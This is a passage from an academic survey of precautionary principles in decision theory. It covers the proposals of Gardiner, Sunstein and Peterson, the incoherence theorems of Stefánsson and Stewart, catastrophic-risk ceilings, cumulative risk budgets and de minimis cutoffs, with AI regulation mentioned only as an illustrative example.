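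Gardiner is right that a high price doesn't by itself take a case outside his principle. Steel's summary, which requires the precaution to cost very little, leaves this out. But someone who thinks the delayed luxuries unimportant should also give them a low value in an expected-value calculation, and will probably reach the same conclusion. Probabilities raise a similar problem. Gardiner acknowledges that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change attaches them to many of its projections, mostly from expert judgement. He thinks that anyone who accepts those probabilities already has sufficient reason for significant action, and that his principle can guide those who reject them, so both groups should act.

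Clarke objects that the principle misses many cases in which people appeal to precaution. Opponents of genetically modified crops, for example, care a lot about feeding the world, but argue that the crops probably won't do so and that other methods could. Gardiner would treat both claims as arguments that there is little to gain, a reading Clarke finds implausible. The claim about other methods fits Gardiner's condition, because if people could have enough food anyway, the crops add little above the guaranteed minimum. The claim that the crops will probably fail is different, because it relies on a judgement of how likely the benefits are.

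Aldred (2013), in *Justifying precautionary policies*, moves further from expected-value reasoning. He argues that a flexible combination of uncertainty and incommensurability can justify precaution. Two values are incommensurable if no common scale measures them both. On this reading, people can care little for even a large gain because no amount of it could make up for the disaster.

Suppose the risky option brings 1,000,000 instead of 1, and the possible loss is the collapse of a country's food supply. Expected-value reasoning requires a number for that loss. If the number is −1 billion, the gamble is acceptable at any chance of collapse below 1 in 1,001, as before. Someone who thinks no such number exists can refuse the gamble without first finding out whether the chance is that low. This verdict is distinct from that of expected-value reasoning, and it isn't trivial, because refusing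 means giving up a possible gain of a million.

It also depends heavily on the refusal to compare. Harsanyi's traveller risks death for a better salary, and death and salaries look about as incommensurable as any two things. Aldred could reply that the traveller knows the odds, but people also take up new sports without any idea how often those sports kill people. Incommensurability can also make maximin unusable. Clarke points out that people may be unable to say whether extreme global warming is worse than extreme famine. If so, they can't rank a policy that risks one against a policy that risks the other.

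The philosopher Henry Shue applied Rawls's conditions to the choice between ambitious and unambitious emissions cuts, arguing that ambitious cuts would have acceptable results for everyone affected. Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, find this much too optimistic. In their view, nobody knows in enough detail what a working energy system without carbon emissions would look like, or how to build one in time. A government that moves quickly may lose power to one that does nothing, or drive polluting industries abroad. Some of the measures may themselves carry catastrophic risks. If so, no policy guarantees an acceptable minimum, and Gardiner's principle does not apply to climate change, which he considers a paradigm case.

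### Sunstein's principle for catastrophes

Although Sunstein thinks the strong version forbids every option, he has long defended a narrower principle for catastrophic risks. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) he found maximin appealing under uncertainty, particularly for extremely bad outcomes. In *Maximin* (2020) he called it "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, but made four exceptions. In two of these, conventional cost-benefit analysis may already recommend removing the worst case, either because it is fairly probable or because it is bad enough to outweigh a very low probability. The third covers "fat tails", in which very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones. The fourth is Knightian uncertainty, the extreme case of deep uncertainty, in which people can't assign any probabilities. In *Averting Catastrophe* (2021) he argued that maximin may be necessary when officials lack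 important information and the worst case is disastrous.

The economist Milton Friedman rejected the distinction between risk and uncertainty because we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every event. If he is right, we can always calculate expected values, and we never need maximin to make up for missing probabilities. Sunstein answers that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strange noises, yet the dogs still face uncertainty, and so do people. The philosopher Jon Elster makes a similar point with a political scientist who, when pressed, gives a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, though nobody would act on that number.

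This disagreement affects what people should do. Suppose an official can gain 1 by risking a loss of 1,000, and guesses that the chance of the loss is 1 in 10,000. Anyone who treats the guess as a usable probability should gamble, because the expected value is 0.90. Under Gardiner's principle, the official should discount the guess and play safe, and Sunstein's reasoning supports the same choice. Both therefore rule out an option that expected-value reasoning recommends only to someone willing to calculate with such a guess.

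Sunstein concedes that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare. Regulators can usually place the chance of catastrophe within some range, such as 1 to 5 per cent. With stakes of 1 and 1,000, every figure in that range favours the safe option on expected value alone. Likewise, a regulation that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion is worth adopting wherever in that range the true benefit lies.

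Sunstein loosens Gardiner's requirement that people care little for the gains, which he thinks real policies hardly ever meet. He would have officials ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much they would lose by following maximin. Suppose that allowing a new technology might bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or, at worst, a net loss of $10 million. Maximin requires a ban, but Sunstein would consider allowing the technology if a loss of $10 million is tolerable. He also imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability and just as many lesser dangers, some with a 90 per cent chance of happening. If it follows maximin, it may spend everything on a single possible catastrophe and have nothing left for the lesser dangers, even the very likely ones.

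Sunstein's test does apply to some harder cases. Suppose that caution means giving up a gain of 100 instead of 1, that the possible loss is still 1,000, and that its chance is between 1 and 30 per cent. The break-even chance is 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent, which falls within that range, so expected-value reasoning can't settle the choice. Gardiner's principle doesn't apply if people care about the 100. Sunstein would have them compare a loss of 1,000 with a sacrifice of 100, but he doesn't say how much worse the loss must be to justify the sacrifice. He thinks maximin makes most sense when one worst case is much worse than the other, the possible gains are not hugely different and the precaution does not bring extremely significant losses. In the hardest cases, he writes, people must make a judgement that decision theory can't specify.

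He supports strong protective measures when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he includes artificial intelligence among his examples. But he warns that eliminating the worst cases of AI would sacrifice extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. His test covers more cases than Gardiner's, largely because it doesn't give definite answers. Two officials who disagree about the size of AI's gains could apply it sincerely and reach opposite conclusions.

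### Hartzell-Nichols's catastrophic principle

Lauren Hartzell-Nichols rejects a single precautionary principle and prefers several, each for a narrow range of threats. In *A Climate of Risk* (2017) she defends one for catastrophes, with a framework for applying it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes eight conditions, which cover what counts as a catastrophe, how much people must know about it and what makes a precaution appropriate. Under the framework, decision-makers use every available source of information, assess how likely the harm is in different scenarios, list the possible precautions and how effective they are, and identify who must carry them out.

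Assigning responsibility improves on Gardiner's conditions, which don't specify who has to act. But a competent cost-benefit analyst would also want to know how likely the harm is and how well each remedy works. Steigleder and colleagues, who praise how carefully she developed her principle, argue that catastrophic principles of this kind apply only if people can avoid the disaster at relatively low cost. She therefore gives officials more guidance than Gardiner does on how to investigate a threat, but no way to decide what to do when precaution is very expensive.

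Maximin still faces difficulties even if cost is no obstacle. Suppose every available policy might end in catastrophe, and all the catastrophes would be equally bad. Maximin then ranks the policies as equal, even if the evidence clearly shows that one is far more likely than the others to end in catastrophe.

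## Peterson's version: a sufficient difference in catastrophic risk

Unlike maximin, Martin Peterson's version compares how likely each option is to end in catastrophe. In *The precautionary principle is incoherent* (2006), he looked for a principle so weak that no advocate of precaution could reasonably reject it, and then argued that even this one conflicts with rational choice. It applies when two options might each end in catastrophe, and it tells people to prefer the safer one if these conditions hold:

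1. The two catastrophes are equally bad.
2. Neither is negligibly unlikely.
3. One option is sufficiently more likely than the other to end in catastrophe.

Peterson doesn't define "negligibly" or "sufficiently", so advocates who would draw these lines in different places can all accept the principle.

People can apply Peterson's version without numerical probabilities, as Stefánsson (2018) explains in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*. He imagines an official considering solar geoengineering, an attempt to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. She may have good evidence that geoengineering would make a warming catastrophe less likely, without knowing by how much. Applying the principle requires only comparative likelihoods of this kind and some sense of which differences are large.

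Taken alone, the principle is consistent. When all the options risk the same catastrophe, it cannot rule out the least risky one, because no other option is less likely to cause that catastrophe. It also avoids the problem of Manson's dictatorship, because the probability of that outcome is negligible. If emission cuts would reduce the chance of a climate catastrophe from 20 to 10 per cent, and 10 percentage points is a sufficient difference, the principle favours the cuts.

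Peterson's charge therefore differs from Sunstein's. Peterson argues that the principle conflicts with other rules that a rational person should follow. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, remarks that "inconsistent with other conditions" would describe this better than "incoherent".

### Equal chances of unequal catastrophes

Peterson proved two theorems. The first concerns a blunter principle, which ranks one option above another if it is less likely to end in catastrophe, however small the difference. It also treats two options as equally good if they are equally likely to end in catastrophe. Peterson combined this principle with a premise he called covariance, which holds that, other things being equal, an option improves when a bad outcome becomes less likely.

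Suppose option X has a 4 per cent chance of killing a thousand people and a 1 per cent chance of killing a million. Option Y reverses these chances, and the two options are otherwise identical. Each has a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, so the blunt principle treats them as equally good. But X is clearly better, as covariance implies, because it makes the worse catastrophe less likely and the lesser one more likely.

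Peterson's proof also assumed that people can rank all their options, and that they never prefer one option to another if its results are no better whatever happens. Stewart (2024) proves in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* that the clash arises without either assumption. The example of X and Y follows his proof.

A defender can avoid this theorem, while giving up little, by dropping the clause about equal chances. People who worry about catastrophes don't have to be indifferent between a thousand deaths and a million, and Stewart concedes that advocates of precaution might not accept the clause.

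### Paying for a higher risk

The second theorem's conclusion is harder to avoid because the theorem uses the weaker principle, with all three conditions. Peterson combined this principle with three other premises, which he explains for non-specialists in *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making* (2007).

One of them is dominance. Suppose someone feels ill and has a pill that might help. They have already paid for it, it has no side effects, and they can't keep it for another illness. Whatever happens, taking the pill leaves them at least as well off as not taking it, so they should not prefer to skip it.

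Another premise is that people have a complete and transitive ranking of their options. The ranking is complete if they can compare any two options. It is transitive if A is at least as good as C whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C.

The remaining premise is the trade-off condition, which the literature calls Archimedean. In Peterson's medical example, a patient's chance of a fever rises and their chance of a headache falls, which makes their situation slightly worse. Under the condition, some reduction in their chance of dying would exactly make up for this. Boyer-Kassem illustrates it with a gamble with equal chances of gaining 10, gaining 5, losing 5 and losing 10. Moving 10 percentage points of probability from the gain of 10 to the gain of 5 lowers the expected value by 0.5, and moving 10 points from the loss of 10 to the loss of 5 restores it.

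Conversely, the condition implies that better chances of an ordinary benefit can make up for some increase in the risk of catastrophe. Most people seem to accept this. In March 2006, six healthy volunteers in London became critically ill after receiving a new antibody, TGN1412, in an early clinical trial. Peterson argued that such trials must continue because there is no other way to find out whether a drug is safe and effective. Stefánsson gives the example of artificial intelligence, which many scholars have warned could cause a catastrophe. Most people still support research on it because it promises benefits such as fewer traffic deaths and more accurate diagnoses.

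Peterson proved that the precautionary principle and these three premises can't all be true. He thought the three premises were fundamental to rational choice, so he concluded that people should give up the principle as a rule for choosing actions.

Steel objected to the demand that one change should exactly offset another. An official might only be able to sort outcomes into excellent, good, poor and catastrophic, and to grade the evidence for each as strong, some, minimal or merely possible. Steel thinks that it would then be arbitrary to say how much more evidence of a catastrophe would exactly cancel out some extra evidence of an excellent outcome. Boyer-Kassem suggests Peterson could reply that a better-informed person might use a finer scale, and that the proof only needs a point of balance to exist, whether or not the official can find it.

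Stefánsson avoids the problem by removing the word "precisely". His weaker trade-off condition requires only that ordinary benefits can at least make up for some non-negligible increase in the likelihood of catastrophe. Someone may not know which benefit would exactly balance a slightly higher risk, yet be certain that an enormous benefit would more than make up for it. He proves that this condition, the precautionary principle and transitivity are jointly inconsistent. His proof doesn't use dominance or assume that people can compare every pair of options.

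### A cycle of acceptable steps

To see how the clash arises, suppose that a difference of 3 percentage points is sufficient and that anything smaller is not. The four options in the table all risk the same catastrophe, valued at −1,000. An excellent result is worth 100 and an ordinary one 0.

| Option | Catastrophe | Excellent result | Ordinary result | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 20% | 75% | −30 |
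| B | 6% | 32% | 62% | −28 |
| C | 7% | 44% | 49% | −26 |
| D | 8% | 56% | 36% | −24 |

Moving from A to B adds 1 point to the risk of catastrophe and 12 points to the chance of an excellent result. Anyone who accepts this exchange regards B as at least as good as A. The precautionary principle allows this, because 1 point is not a sufficient difference. The steps from B to C and from C to D involve the same changes, so C is at least as good as B, and D at least as good as C. By transitivity, D is at least as good as A. But D is 3 points riskier than A, which is a sufficient difference, so the principle ranks A above D.

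Expected-value reasoning ranks D first, whereas the principle ranks A above D. That verdict isn't trivial, since choosing A means giving up a 36-point improvement in the chance of an excellent result. But among all four options, the principle rules out only D and doesn't help in choosing among A, B and C.

The proof needs a series of steps that are each too small for the principle to forbid but add up to a difference that it does forbid. It doesn't need the expected values or any other numbers. Raising the standard for a sufficient difference only makes the series longer. If a sufficient difference is 50 points, then 50 steps of 1 point each lead to the same contradiction.

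Stefánsson cites a well-known argument against giving up transitivity, which is that people with intransitive preferences can lose money for nothing. Someone who has D would pay a little to exchange it for A, because the principle ranks A higher. They would then accept B in place of A, C in place of B and D in place of C, so they would have D again but less money. He acknowledges that a few philosophers, including Larry Temkin, have argued against transitivity, but most regard it as a requirement on any good rule for making decisions.

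A similar problem arises when risks build up across separate decisions. Suppose farmers apply to use three non-interacting chemicals, each of which would add 1 percentage point to the chance of an environmental disaster. Under the principle, a regulator who considers them one at a time may approve each for the sake of better harvests. If she considers all three together, the principle requires her to prefer approving none, since the difference in risk is now 3 percentage points. Stefánsson proves, without using transitivity, that the principle and the weak trade-off condition can produce conflicts of this kind.

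### Unlisted outcomes and the likeliest disaster

Boyer-Kassem attacks the second theorem on three grounds. One is that its premises compare outcomes, so somebody must be able to list them. Yet precaution seems most important when people can't foresee what might go wrong. Before anyone suspected that chlorofluorocarbons destroyed ozone, for example, nobody could have compared the likelihoods of ozone loss under different policies. He argues that even if the theorem were sound, it would not cover such cases.

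Peterson (2017) replied in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* that the theorem assumes nothing about what the decision-maker knows, and requires only that someone with more information could rank the outcomes. In *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, Boyer-Kassem (2017) accepted this for likelihoods but not for values, because some outcomes might remain incomparable however much people learned about them.

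The objection about unlisted outcomes limits the theorem but does little to support the principle. An official who can't say what the possible catastrophes are can't judge that one policy is sufficiently more likely than another to cause them. She then gets no guidance from the principle, so there is nothing for the theorem to refute. Stefánsson adds that nobody has yet formulated a plausible and precise rule, cautious or otherwise, for decisions in which people know that their list of possible outcomes is incomplete.

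Boyer-Kassem's next objection concerns options that can go wrong in several ways. In Peterson's formal statement, the principle compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each option. In Boyer-Kassem's example, a nuclear plant is leaking, and a repair team can try method X or method Y. Either method could fix the leak or kill the team, depending on the plant's unknown condition. The percentages below are invented but follow the structure of his example.

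| Method | First state (82%) | Second state (6%) | Four further states (3% each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Leak repaired | Leak repaired | Team dies |
| Y | Leak repaired | Team dies | Leak repaired |

X kills the team in four states, each with a probability of 3 per cent, for a total of 12 per cent. Y kills them in one state, with a probability of 6 per cent. Any sensible form of precaution favours Y. But the most likely fatal state has a probability of 3 per cent under X and 6 per cent under Y, so Peterson's principle favours X. If the planners merge X's four fatal states into one, the principle favours Y instead.

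Stefánsson answers that decision theorists normally treat states with the same results as a single state, so the planners should merge them. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because the four states could involve different explosions with slightly different casualties, and nobody has a firm rule for when to merge those. He therefore prefers to restrict Peterson's principle to decisions in which each option has only one possible catastrophe. A complete precautionary principle would have to cover other decisions too, but it should agree with Peterson's in these simple ones. If Peterson's principle gives unacceptable advice there, so does the complete one, and it is wrong too.

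This is a good answer. Options A to D all involve the same single catastrophe, so it makes no difference whether we count only the most likely disaster or all of them. The leaking plant example shows that Peterson's principle would be a poor general guide for regulators, but it doesn't remove the cycle.

### Refusing the trade

Boyer-Kassem's third objection is the most important. Peterson explained precaution by saying that some outcomes are so bad that people should avoid them even if the potential benefit of risking them is enormous. Boyer-Kassem takes this to mean that catastrophes and ordinary goods have incommensurable values. The trade-off condition assumes that ordinary goods can make up for catastrophes. So anyone who accepts the precautionary principle for Peterson's reason has already rejected the condition, and the conflict between the two is unsurprising.

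His broader worry is that it may be unfair to balance an economic gain in one place against deaths in another, since environmental damage, illness and lost income affect different people in different ways. A theorem that assumes such comparisons will not persuade someone who objects to them on moral grounds.

Peterson granted that the intuition behind the trade-off condition is "at odds with the precautionary principle". Boyer-Kassem considers this concession decisive, because defenders offer the principle as a replacement for cost-benefit analysis in some decisions and so have no reason to accept a condition that comes from it. He thinks the theorem shows where the two approaches differ, and that choosing between them is a question of how people value different outcomes, not of rationality.

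An appeal to incommensurability may not be enough to reject Stefánsson's weak trade-off condition. He asks us to suppose that freedom and pleasure are incommensurable parts of a good life, and that we can score each from 1 to 10. There may be no answer to whether a life with 4 units of pleasure and 6 of freedom is better than one with 6 of pleasure and 4 of freedom. But a life with 10 of pleasure and 2 of freedom may still be at least as good as one with 2 of pleasure and 3 of freedom. If so, people can make some trades between incommensurable goods, which is all the condition requires.

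To reject the condition on these grounds, a defender needs the much stronger claim that no ordinary benefit could ever make up for any increase in the risk of catastrophe. Stefánsson calls this too implausible to deserve serious discussion, though he admits he has little hope of persuading those who believe it. Steel can't easily respond this way, because he accepts that Peterson's principle follows from his own version of precaution and reports that defenders often dismiss absolutist readings as unfair distortions.

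### Stewart's general theorem

Peterson thought a similar theorem should be possible for incommensurable outcomes, once someone worked out which choices between them are permissible. He tentatively suggested that if it is permissible to choose one of two incomparable options, it is also permissible to choose the other. Boyer-Kassem doubted that anyone could extend the theorem in this way, because both the trade-off condition and the complete ranking would need rewriting.

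Stewart does rewrite them, dropping the ranking and considering only which options are acceptable in a given choice. Someone might be torn between two ways of evaluating three policies. On one, the first policy is best, the second is in the middle and the third is worst, while the other reverses the order. This person could accept either the first policy or the third without thinking that one is better or that they are equally good. The second policy is not acceptable, because it is best on neither evaluation. This also counts against Peterson's suggestion, since the second policy is incomparable with the first, which is acceptable.

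Stewart treats uncertainty in a similar way. He allows for a set of probability assessments, and one event counts as at least as likely as another only if it is at least as likely on every assessment in the set. If some assessments make the first event more likely and others make the second more likely, the likelihoods are not comparable. This covers deep uncertainty, including the extreme case in which the evidence rules out no assessment.

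In this setting, the precautionary principle is a rule about which options are acceptable. Suppose two options each have one catastrophic outcome, neither outcome is preferable to the other, and both have a non-negligible probability. If the second option is sufficiently more likely than the first to end in catastrophe, the second is not acceptable in a choice between them.

Stewart's trade-off premise is that, for at least one pair of options, X and Y, Y is acceptable in a choice between the two even though it is sufficiently more likely than X to end in catastrophe. The two options must have the same possible outcomes, of which exactly one is catastrophic and none is negligibly unlikely.

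The proof uses a pair of options that fits the description. The trade-off premise implies that Y is acceptable, but the precautionary principle implies that it isn't, so the principle and the premise can't both be true.

The argument is this short because its premise is a counterexample to the principle. The principle rules out every option of a certain kind, and according to the premise, one of those options is acceptable. In the same way, "lying is always wrong" is inconsistent with "some lies are permissible", but this shows only that people who accept an absolute ban on lying must reject every supposed exception, not that the ban is incoherent.

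Stewart describes the conflict as one between trade-off reasoning and precautionary reasoning. He thinks his premise is useful because it is hard to deny. A defender who denies it must hold that no such pair of options exists, and therefore that no benefit could ever justify a sufficient increase in the risk of catastrophe.

How hard the denial is to defend depends on the terms that Peterson left vague. If the deaths of ten repair workers count as a catastrophe, as in the example of the leaking plant, the denial looks absurd, since societies accept risks of that size when they build bridges and tunnels. If only human extinction counts, many people would readily say that no increase in prosperity is worth an extra 3 per cent chance of it. A defender could make the denial easier still by requiring a difference of 50 percentage points.

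Requiring a larger difference doesn't help against Stefánsson's theorem, because the cycle then takes more steps. Stewart notes that his own premise is weaker than Stefánsson's in that it concerns only one pair of options and doesn't require anyone to rank them. But it is more demanding in another way, since some increase in risk large enough to trigger the principle must be acceptable. In the earlier example, Stewart's premise would be that D is acceptable when the alternative is A. Stefánsson argues for that conclusion from three smaller trades, none of which the principle forbids. Stefánsson's theorem covers fewer cases, but it gives someone who starts out sympathetic to precaution a better reason to worry.

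The two theorems show that the principle is incompatible with certain other commitments, not that it contradicts itself. Steel has told Stefánsson that he reads the results this way, as identifying which parts of standard decision theory a defender must reject. Peterson's principle is consistent and sometimes disagrees with expected-value reasoning, so it is a counterexample to the dilemma as critics usually state it. Critics can still argue that the principle requires its defenders to reject too much of standard decision theory.

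### What the defender gives up

A defender who gives up transitivity could use the principle to eliminate options and then choose the remaining option with the highest expected value. When A, B, C and D are all available, the principle eliminates D, and C has the highest expected value of the rest. If A becomes unavailable, the principle no longer eliminates D, because D is only 2 points riskier than B. The defender must then switch from C to D.

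The switch violates a condition that Stewart describes as central to theories of choice, although his own theorems don't rely on it. The condition is that an acceptable option should remain acceptable when other options are removed. The defender could answer that A matters even though nobody chooses it, because it shows how much of D's risk is avoidable. This answer has some merit, but it would give a company that wants permission for D a reason to keep A off the list.

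The defender could also keep transitivity and refuse only some of the trades. They could sort risks into bands, for example from 4 per cent up to but not including 6, then from 6 up to but not including 8. They would always prefer a lower band to a higher one, but allow trade-offs within a band. This ranking is transitive, and it obeys Peterson's principle because any two risks that are 3 points apart fall into different bands. Stefánsson leaves open whether anyone can reject his weak trade-off condition without becoming an absolutist. A defender who uses bands can do so, because they accept many trades and violate his condition only near the top of each band, where every increase that isn't negligible moves the risk into a higher band.

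The lines are difficult to defend, however. The defender would accept an increase from 4.1 to 5.9 per cent for a large enough benefit, but would reject an increase from 5.9 to 6.1 per cent however large the benefit. A single ceiling on catastrophic risk has the same kind of sharp cutoff, and Stefánsson has a separate theorem against such ceilings.

The defender could also keep both kinds of reasoning and apply them in a fixed order. Stewart would consider trade-offs first and use precaution only to choose among the options that remain. The precautionary principle then can't rule out D if D is the only option with a good enough balance of risks and benefits. Putting the avoidance of catastrophe first would preserve the verdict against D, but it would also mean refusing even the single extra point of risk that separates B from A.

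## The ceiling version: keep catastrophic risk below a limit

Peterson's principle concerns the difference between two risks, but a defender of precaution might care more about whether a risk is too high. Stefánsson therefore examines a second principle, for choices between two options that could cause equally bad catastrophes. Under this principle, if the probability of catastrophe exceeds a fixed limit with only one of the options, people should prefer the other.

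Stefánsson sets the limit by comparison with a chosen event, rather than as a number. The event might be drawing the one black ball from a bag of twenty. That amounts to a ceiling of 5 per cent, but an official can apply it without estimating the catastrophe's probability, provided she can tell whether it is more likely than the draw.

### Which options a ceiling rules out

Options A, B, C and D, which Peterson's principle ranked in a cycle, carry risks of 5, 6, 7 and 8 per cent. Under a 5 per cent ceiling, A is at the limit and the others exceed it, so A ranks above all three. The ceiling principle doesn't rank B, C and D against each other. If the official ranks them by expected value, the full order is A, D, C, B.

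This order is transitive. The ceiling divides options into two groups and ranks everything in the safer group above everything in the other. Any step from the safer group to the other is therefore unacceptable, however small, so no series of acceptable steps can lead there.

Expected-value reasoning selects D, but the ceiling selects A because no benefit can justify exceeding the limit. If an excellent result were worth a million instead of 100, D's expected value would be almost 360,000 higher than A's, and the ceiling would still select A.

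The principle is also consistent, because an option can lose only to an alternative that stays within the limit. But when every option exceeds the limit, the principle gives no guidance. If doing nothing carries a risk of 8 per cent and a precaution would reduce it to 6, both exceed the limit, and the principle doesn't favour the precaution. The same would be true if the precaution reduced the risk from 80 per cent to 6. A regulator therefore needs another rule for the most dangerous situations.

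A ceiling also conflicts directly with the weak trade-off condition, because once an option is exactly at the limit, no benefit can make up for any further risk. Stefánsson could have relied on this conflict, but he weakens the condition to exempt options at the limit and looks for a different problem.

### Good parts and a bad whole

Suppose someone is choosing between living in Boston and Miami. The overall comparison is too hard, so they compare the cities season by season. If they prefer Boston in every season, they should prefer it overall. Stefánsson calls the general rule sub-alternative dominance: if every part of one plan is at least as good as the matching part of another, the whole plan is at least as good.

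The risk of a whole plan can be higher than the risk of each of its parts, because the parts must all happen if the plan goes ahead, as the seasons do. Possible states of the world are different, because only one of them is actual. The overall chance of rain tomorrow can't be higher than both the chance of rain if it is warm and the chance if it is not.

Without a restriction, the rule has easy counterexamples. Someone may prefer a few drinks to none on any given evening, yet prefer never drinking to drinking every evening. Stefánsson excludes such cases with an independence condition, which requires that choosing one part of a plan not affect how likely or desirable another part's outcomes are. The drinker's plan fails this condition if each night of drinking makes terrible remorse more likely after the next. A plan to use two chemicals fails it if one worsens a side effect of the other.

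A ceiling can break the rule even when the parts are independent. Suppose a government with a 5 per cent ceiling runs two unrelated programmes, each with a cautious and an ambitious version.

| Plan | Risk from first programme | Risk from second programme | Risk of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cautious | 1% | 1% | 2.0% |
| Both ambitious | 3% | 3% | 5.9% |

The chance that both ambitious programmes avoid catastrophe is 0.97 × 0.97, or 94.1 per cent, so the chance of catastrophe is 5.9 per cent. Each ambitious programme is under the ceiling, so officials who consider it on its own may prefer it to the cautious form for its benefits. By sub-alternative dominance, they should then regard the ambitious plan as at least as good as the cautious one. But the principle ranks the cautious plan higher, because only the ambitious plan exceeds the ceiling.

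Expected-value reasoning avoids this conflict. Suppose each ambitious form brings extra benefits worth 30, and each catastrophe would be a separate loss of 1,000. The extra 2 percentage points of risk add an expected loss of 20 per programme, so the ambitious form is better by 10 for each programme and by 20 for the two together.

Stefánsson grants that defenders of precaution might be able to accept this result, since it is doubtful that coherence requires sub-alternative dominance in the way it requires transitivity. A defender can add that a ceiling is meant to limit total risk, so a plan may well be unacceptable even if each of its parts is acceptable.

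The practical problem is harder to dismiss. People usually deal with a large decision by breaking it into smaller ones, and a ceiling makes that unsafe, as Peterson's principle did for the regulator who judged farm chemicals one at a time. To be sure of never approving a set that her own rule forbids, she would have to consider together every chemical that anyone might ever submit for approval. Smaller risks only postpone the problem. If each chemical carries an independent risk of one in a thousand, the 52nd approval takes the total above 5 per cent. A regulator who licenses AI systems one at a time would have the same problem.

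The problem also arises outside precaution, as Stefánsson (2024) acknowledges in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*. Many decision rules give different answers to a series of small choices than to one large choice, for example when each of many acts does trivial harm but the harms add up.

### A budget for risk

The obvious reply is to apply the ceiling to the combined risk of all approved programmes. Under this cumulative risk budget, approving one programme with a risk of 3 per cent would leave room for another with a risk of up to about 2.1 per cent. A second ambitious programme would have to be made safer or postponed, so the regulator would never approve a set of programmes that the ceiling forbids.

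This works, but someone must decide which risks count towards the total. A volume from the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, contrasts limits on individual substances with limits on the sum of many small risks. A regulator might add up everything that one factory releases, or only what reaches people through air, drinking water or food. A company could meet some of these limits and exceed others.

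The budget also needs a time period. A limit of 5 per cent a year, if fully used each year, allows a 64 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe over 20 years. A limit of 5 per cent per century allows an average of only about 0.05 per cent a year, and a single programme with a 3 per cent risk would use up more than half of it.

If the regulator serves applicants in the order they arrive, a slightly useful programme may use up part of the risk budget that a much more valuable one needs later. To avoid this, she would have to forecast future applications and their benefits. She could instead auction shares of the budget, as governments do with permits for carbon emissions. Risk would then have a price, and decisions within the budget would look much like ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The rule would still be precautionary because no benefit could increase the size of the budget.

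Tracking a risk budget takes more information than comparative likelihoods provide. The official with the bag of twenty balls could still ask whether a disaster from any approved programme is more likely than drawing the black one. But to work out how much of the budget is left, she needs numerical probabilities and an understanding of how the risks are related. Two AI systems that each carry a 3 per cent risk have a combined risk of 3 per cent if they would fail only in the same circumstances, perhaps because they share a flaw, but 6 per cent if they could never fail together. Under deep uncertainty, a budget is therefore much harder to apply than a ceiling on a single decision.

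A lower ceiling for each programme would avoid some of this bookkeeping, but the regulator would still have to know how many programmes to expect. With a limit of 2.5 per cent each, two independent programmes stay within 5 per cent overall, but three can reach 7.3 per cent. Stefánsson notes that a ceiling could avoid his theorem by varying enough from one decision to the next, but he doubts that such a rule could guide anyone without being ad hoc. Making the ceiling vague does not easily solve the problem either, since vague thresholds can lead to cycles of choice.

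### Ignoring very small risks

A budget would be easier to manage if regulators could leave out the smallest risks, as a *de minimis* rule allows. *Five charges against the precautionary principle* (Sandin, Peterson and colleagues, 2002) recommends such a rule to defenders of precaution. Its example is a food colouring that gives each person one chance in ten billion billion of developing cancer over a lifetime. A principle that responded to every possible harm would ban the colouring. With a cutoff, regulators can disregard the risk, and they need only judge whether its probability is below the cutoff, not estimate it. The American Food and Drug Administration used similar reasoning to avoid enforcing the Delaney Amendment, which banned all carcinogenic food additives, however small the risk.

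As Steel objected, ignoring risks below a cutoff doesn't help when the precaution's own risk is above it. If doing nothing carries an 8 per cent risk and the precaution carries a 6 per cent risk, a strong version of the precautionary principle forbids both, even if regulators ignore every risk below 1 per cent. Stefánsson's ceiling avoids this contradiction by comparing options, not by ignoring small risks.

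The cutoff is also hard to place. Some people would ignore risks that are no greater than those found in nature, but radon is natural and causes cancer. Others would ignore risks that nobody can detect. Hansson answers this second proposal with the example of substances that each add half a percentage point to the chance of death. If the chance was previously close to zero, investigators can identify the victims, but if it was 10 per cent, the extra deaths cannot be distinguished from random variation, even though the added danger is the same. A numerical cutoff such as one in a million looks arbitrary, so Peterson settled for a vague one.

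Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that rational decision-making has no place for any such cutoff. They begin with the number of people at risk. A one-in-a-million risk of death per person may seem negligible in a town of 10,000, where the chance that anyone will die is about 1 per cent. But if 500 such towns each ignore the risk, 5 million people face it, and the chance of at least one death is over 99 per cent. A near-certain death is not negligible, so regulators should apply the cutoff to the whole population.

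Regulators would also have to apply the cutoff over the long run, accounting for other chemicals they expect people to introduce. No real regulator can do this, and even a perfect reasoner might fail if the future is not yet determined. Using the cutoff properly therefore takes at least as much foresight as using a risk budget, even though the cutoff was meant to save effort.

Another objection applies only to rules that ignore small risks completely. For example, two paints for a playground might be identical except that one can cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. If that risk is below the cutoff, the rule treats the paints as equally good, even though the other paint is safer and no worse in any other way.

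Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) report in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* that Aven and Seif have defended such rules as a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice". In *On the foundation and use of the de minimis principle*, Aven and Seif (2022) also consider views of risk that account for uncertainty as well as probability. Weak evidence may be a good reason to lower the cutoff, but risks below the new cutoff can still add up.

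In *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, the philosopher Martin Smith suggests using ordinary expected value to break ties, which selects the safer paint. This only partly fixes the problem, because if the safer paint costs a penny more, there is no tie and the rule permits the cheaper one.

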